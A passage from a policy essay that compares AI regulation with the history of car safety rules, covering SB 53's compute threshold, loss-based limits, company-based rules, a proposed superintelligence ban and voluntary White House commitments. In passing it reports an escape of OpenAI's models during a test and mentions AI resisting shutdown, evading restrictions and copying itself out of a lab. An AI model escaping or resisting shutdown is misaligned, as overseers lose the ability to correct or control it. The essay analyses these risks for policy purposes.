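OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November the state released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). By then New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

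California got the definition wrong because it wrote the law before anything had gone wrong, which is an argument for waiting. But the state was already preparing stricter rules within months of the hack, while American carmakers had been selling cars for seventy years before Congress reached that point.

### Models under the threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast doubt on the figure of 10^26 operations used in both Californian bills. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train.

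backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the count includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed the threshold. If any did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but the duties that attach to each frontier model don't apply to its smaller models, however capable they are.

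Newsom's warning about smaller models was therefore half right. The models that fell below the threshold are general-purpose, not specialized, and Anthropic learned to train them more efficiently.

Four imaginary models show how the tests differ. A company with billions in revenue built all of them, and better methods made the fourth as capable as the third.

| Training operations and cost | EU rules on systemic risk | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
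|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26, $200 million | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^26, $60 million | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 6 × 10^25, $20 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 5 × 10^24, $2 million | Only if the Commission names it | Not covered | Not covered |

The EU's lower threshold has lasted better, and officials can deal with the case in the last row by naming individual models. SB 53 is harder to correct because only the legislature can change its definitions, though from January 2027 a state department must advise every year on whether to change them.

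Lowering the threshold would cover the efficient models again, but it wouldn't work for long. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A threshold lowered at the same rate would soon cover university projects. Bommasani and colleagues foresaw this problem and advised lawmakers to prepare to replace the measure itself as well as the number.

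One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers often express it as perplexity, where a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

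A limit based on loss would tie the rule to what people have learned instead of to a date, as Congress could have done with its ban on spaceflight rules. It would also account for better methods, because a model that learns more from each operation gets a lower loss. Kaplan welcomes the idea and has published Anthropic's own figures, but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to hack.

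The statement about Claude also matters for enforcement. Several proposals for an international agreement on AI would have inspectors watch large computing centres, on the theory that nobody could train a dangerous model anywhere else. backslashN thinks this is much less workable if frontier models need so little computing. The reply is more cautious, because whether inspections would work depends on how many operations the most dangerous abilities require, and the strongest models may still need far more than the rest.

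### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large AI developers instead of particular models would avoid much of this trouble, because a company would still be covered if it found a cheaper way to train. The law would also cover what happens inside the company before it releases anything. The escape of OpenAI's models during a test shows that this stage can be dangerous. The danger can also reach further than that of a carmaker's prototype, which can hurt people near the test track but can't break into another company.

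SB 53 already does this in part, since its most demanding duties depend on revenue. But revenue is an imperfect test. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without selling a product. A rule based on AI research spending would cover such a company.

Company-based regulation has a larger gap where small developers are concerned. Anyone can download and adapt an open model, and a small group that made one dangerous would fall below any size threshold. The approach works as long as the most dangerous abilities appear first in models from a few rich companies. That has been true so far, but every gain in efficiency shortens the time before smaller developers can copy those abilities.

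A company-based law must also specify what the companies have to do. A law that only requires them to manage their risks well depends on someone outside the company being able to tell good risk management from bad. Aviation inspectors learned to do this from decades of accidents, and nobody has comparable experience with AI.

### Banning a system before anyone builds it

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. British lawmakers have a bill with the same aim. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both bills to fears that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control. Neither country has passed such a law.

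Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The summary doesn't specify which humans the first kind must match. If matching the average person is enough, the ban would arguably cover systems that people use every day.

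The bill would also prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains that this means any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. They include the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and recklessness would be enough for a conviction.

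Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies have now. The best evidence for this comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. The bill bans automating research as well as speeding it up, so it could apply even if lawyers disputed whether that counts as a great acceleration.

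The sponsors accept that current systems have these traits and give this as a reason to pass the bill. They want to pause advanced development until a new federal agency has written rules and set up a way to review models, as Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) also reports. The agency would then supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as hacking or resisting shutdown. By that account, a company could keep an existing model after making it safe.

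That answers the charge that the sponsors made a mistake, but a practical objection remains. A company that had a model with one of the six traits would apparently break the law from the first day, but the agency that could supervise the repair would take months or years to set up. The bill needs a period in which developers can keep such models without using them, or a licence to study them.

Britain's red flag law had a similar fault. Its phrase "any other than Animal Power" was so broad that it covered the petrol car by accident. The AI law's sponsors do mean to cover today's models, but "could lead to" is just as broad and leaves companies unsure which later models it will cover.

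Casar has since suggested a shorter bill that would only stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, until people have more control over it. The present bill uses that term once and doesn't define it. It will be hard to define because, judging by METR's estimate, AI is taking over research gradually, with no obvious point at which a ban would begin to apply. Legislators would have to choose a number, such as the share of research decisions that AI may make without human approval. Any such number would be arbitrary, but police could enforce Connecticut's speed limit of 12 miles an hour even though it was arbitrary too.

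### An accord with its standards still to come

The White House has tried setting a deadline for safety standards before their content is decided. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

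Writing the standards later lets officials use the latest knowledge, after people who understand the systems are in place. It also means the auditors will arrive a month before they have standards to audit against. A month's wait does little harm, but the EU's experience suggests it could be longer, since its standards bodies missed their first deadline by about a year and a half and then delivered only one standard.

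The commitments are also voluntary, as were William Coleman's airbag agreements with General Motors and Ford, which lasted only a few months, until the next administration reopened the rule. An agreement between a president and six companies could end just as easily, and it does not bind other companies.

### How far AI resembles the car

The car is a good guide to the AI people use now but a poor one to the systems that worry Tegmark, partly because the term "AI" covers several of the four states of a technology at once.

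Chatbots and coding assistants are widely used, but the record of their accidents has barely begun. Their main design looks fairly settled, since nearly every leading developer trains a type of neural network called a transformer to predict text and then improves it with reinforcement learning. They resemble the car of the 1920s, which had a common layout, millions of users and few measurements of the harm it caused. The design of AI that keeps learning on the job is less settled, and Ball's two routes are still competing. LeCun's comparison with the jet fits only a superintelligence that nobody can control, which has not yet been built.

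But a settled design limits new dangers less in AI than it did in cars. Once makers had agreed on the petrol car's layout, later models went faster but did the same job and hurt people in the same ways. AI developers can keep the transformer and still get new abilities each year from better training. A regulator who waits for a dominant design in AI may find that it has already arrived and the dangers are still changing.

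People who say AI can't follow the car's timetable most often point to how fast AI develops. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy can't wait decades, as seat belts did. Even by the shortest count, the seat belt delay lasted sixteen years, enough time for dozens of generations of AI models.

But rapid change also makes early rules worse. The sealed-beam headlamp requirement worked well for more than fifteen years, while the threshold of 10^26 operations began to miss frontier models within about two years. In the small model of when to act, faster change raises *H*, the harm from waiting, but lowers *p*, the chance that a detailed rule fits. Both effects favour rules about things that change slowly, such as who must report an accident or who may buy synthetic DNA.

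AI's generality is a bigger problem for the comparison. Cars injure their occupants in many kinds of crash, but nearly always through the second collision, when the body hits the inside of the car, so one measure of force on the body is useful for all of them. An AI model might help a thief write a convincing email, give a patient bad advice or find a flaw in a bank's software. These harms have no common mechanism, and the lack of a theory behind AI tests makes them even harder to measure. Regulators will probably need separate measures for separate dangers.

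The worst case for AI differs from the worst case for cars in kind as well as size. SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. About 100 people die on American roads on an average day, but they die in separate crashes, so researchers can compare cars and correct a fault while most people are still unharmed. Millions of people may use copies of the same AI model, so one flaw can affect all of them at once. Takata's airbags are the closest comparison among cars, but they failed one at a time over many years.

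The case for waiting to regulate AI depends on the premise that people can repair the harm done in the meantime. This premise holds about as well as it did for cars when the harm is an everyday error, such as a chatbot inventing a legal case, but it fails completely for a loss of control over AI that ends in human extinction. The dispute over learning from accidents therefore depends on how likely such a loss of control is.

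An AI model that runs on its developer's own computers can be corrected faster than a car. The developer can change it for every user in a day, or switch it off. A car stays on the road for about twelve years, and the gentler airbags of 1998 did not help children riding in 1995 models. Regulators can therefore be more patient with hosted models than NHTSA could be with airbags, provided that someone monitors the models for harm and has the power to order changes.

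None of this applies once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies people have made. It also doesn't apply to a model that has been stolen or has copied itself out of a laboratory. Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to correct, which would put the strictest checks just before publication, when the developer can still withhold the model. But those checks would fall almost entirely on open models, and Ball thinks open models may turn out to usefully limit the power of the largest companies.
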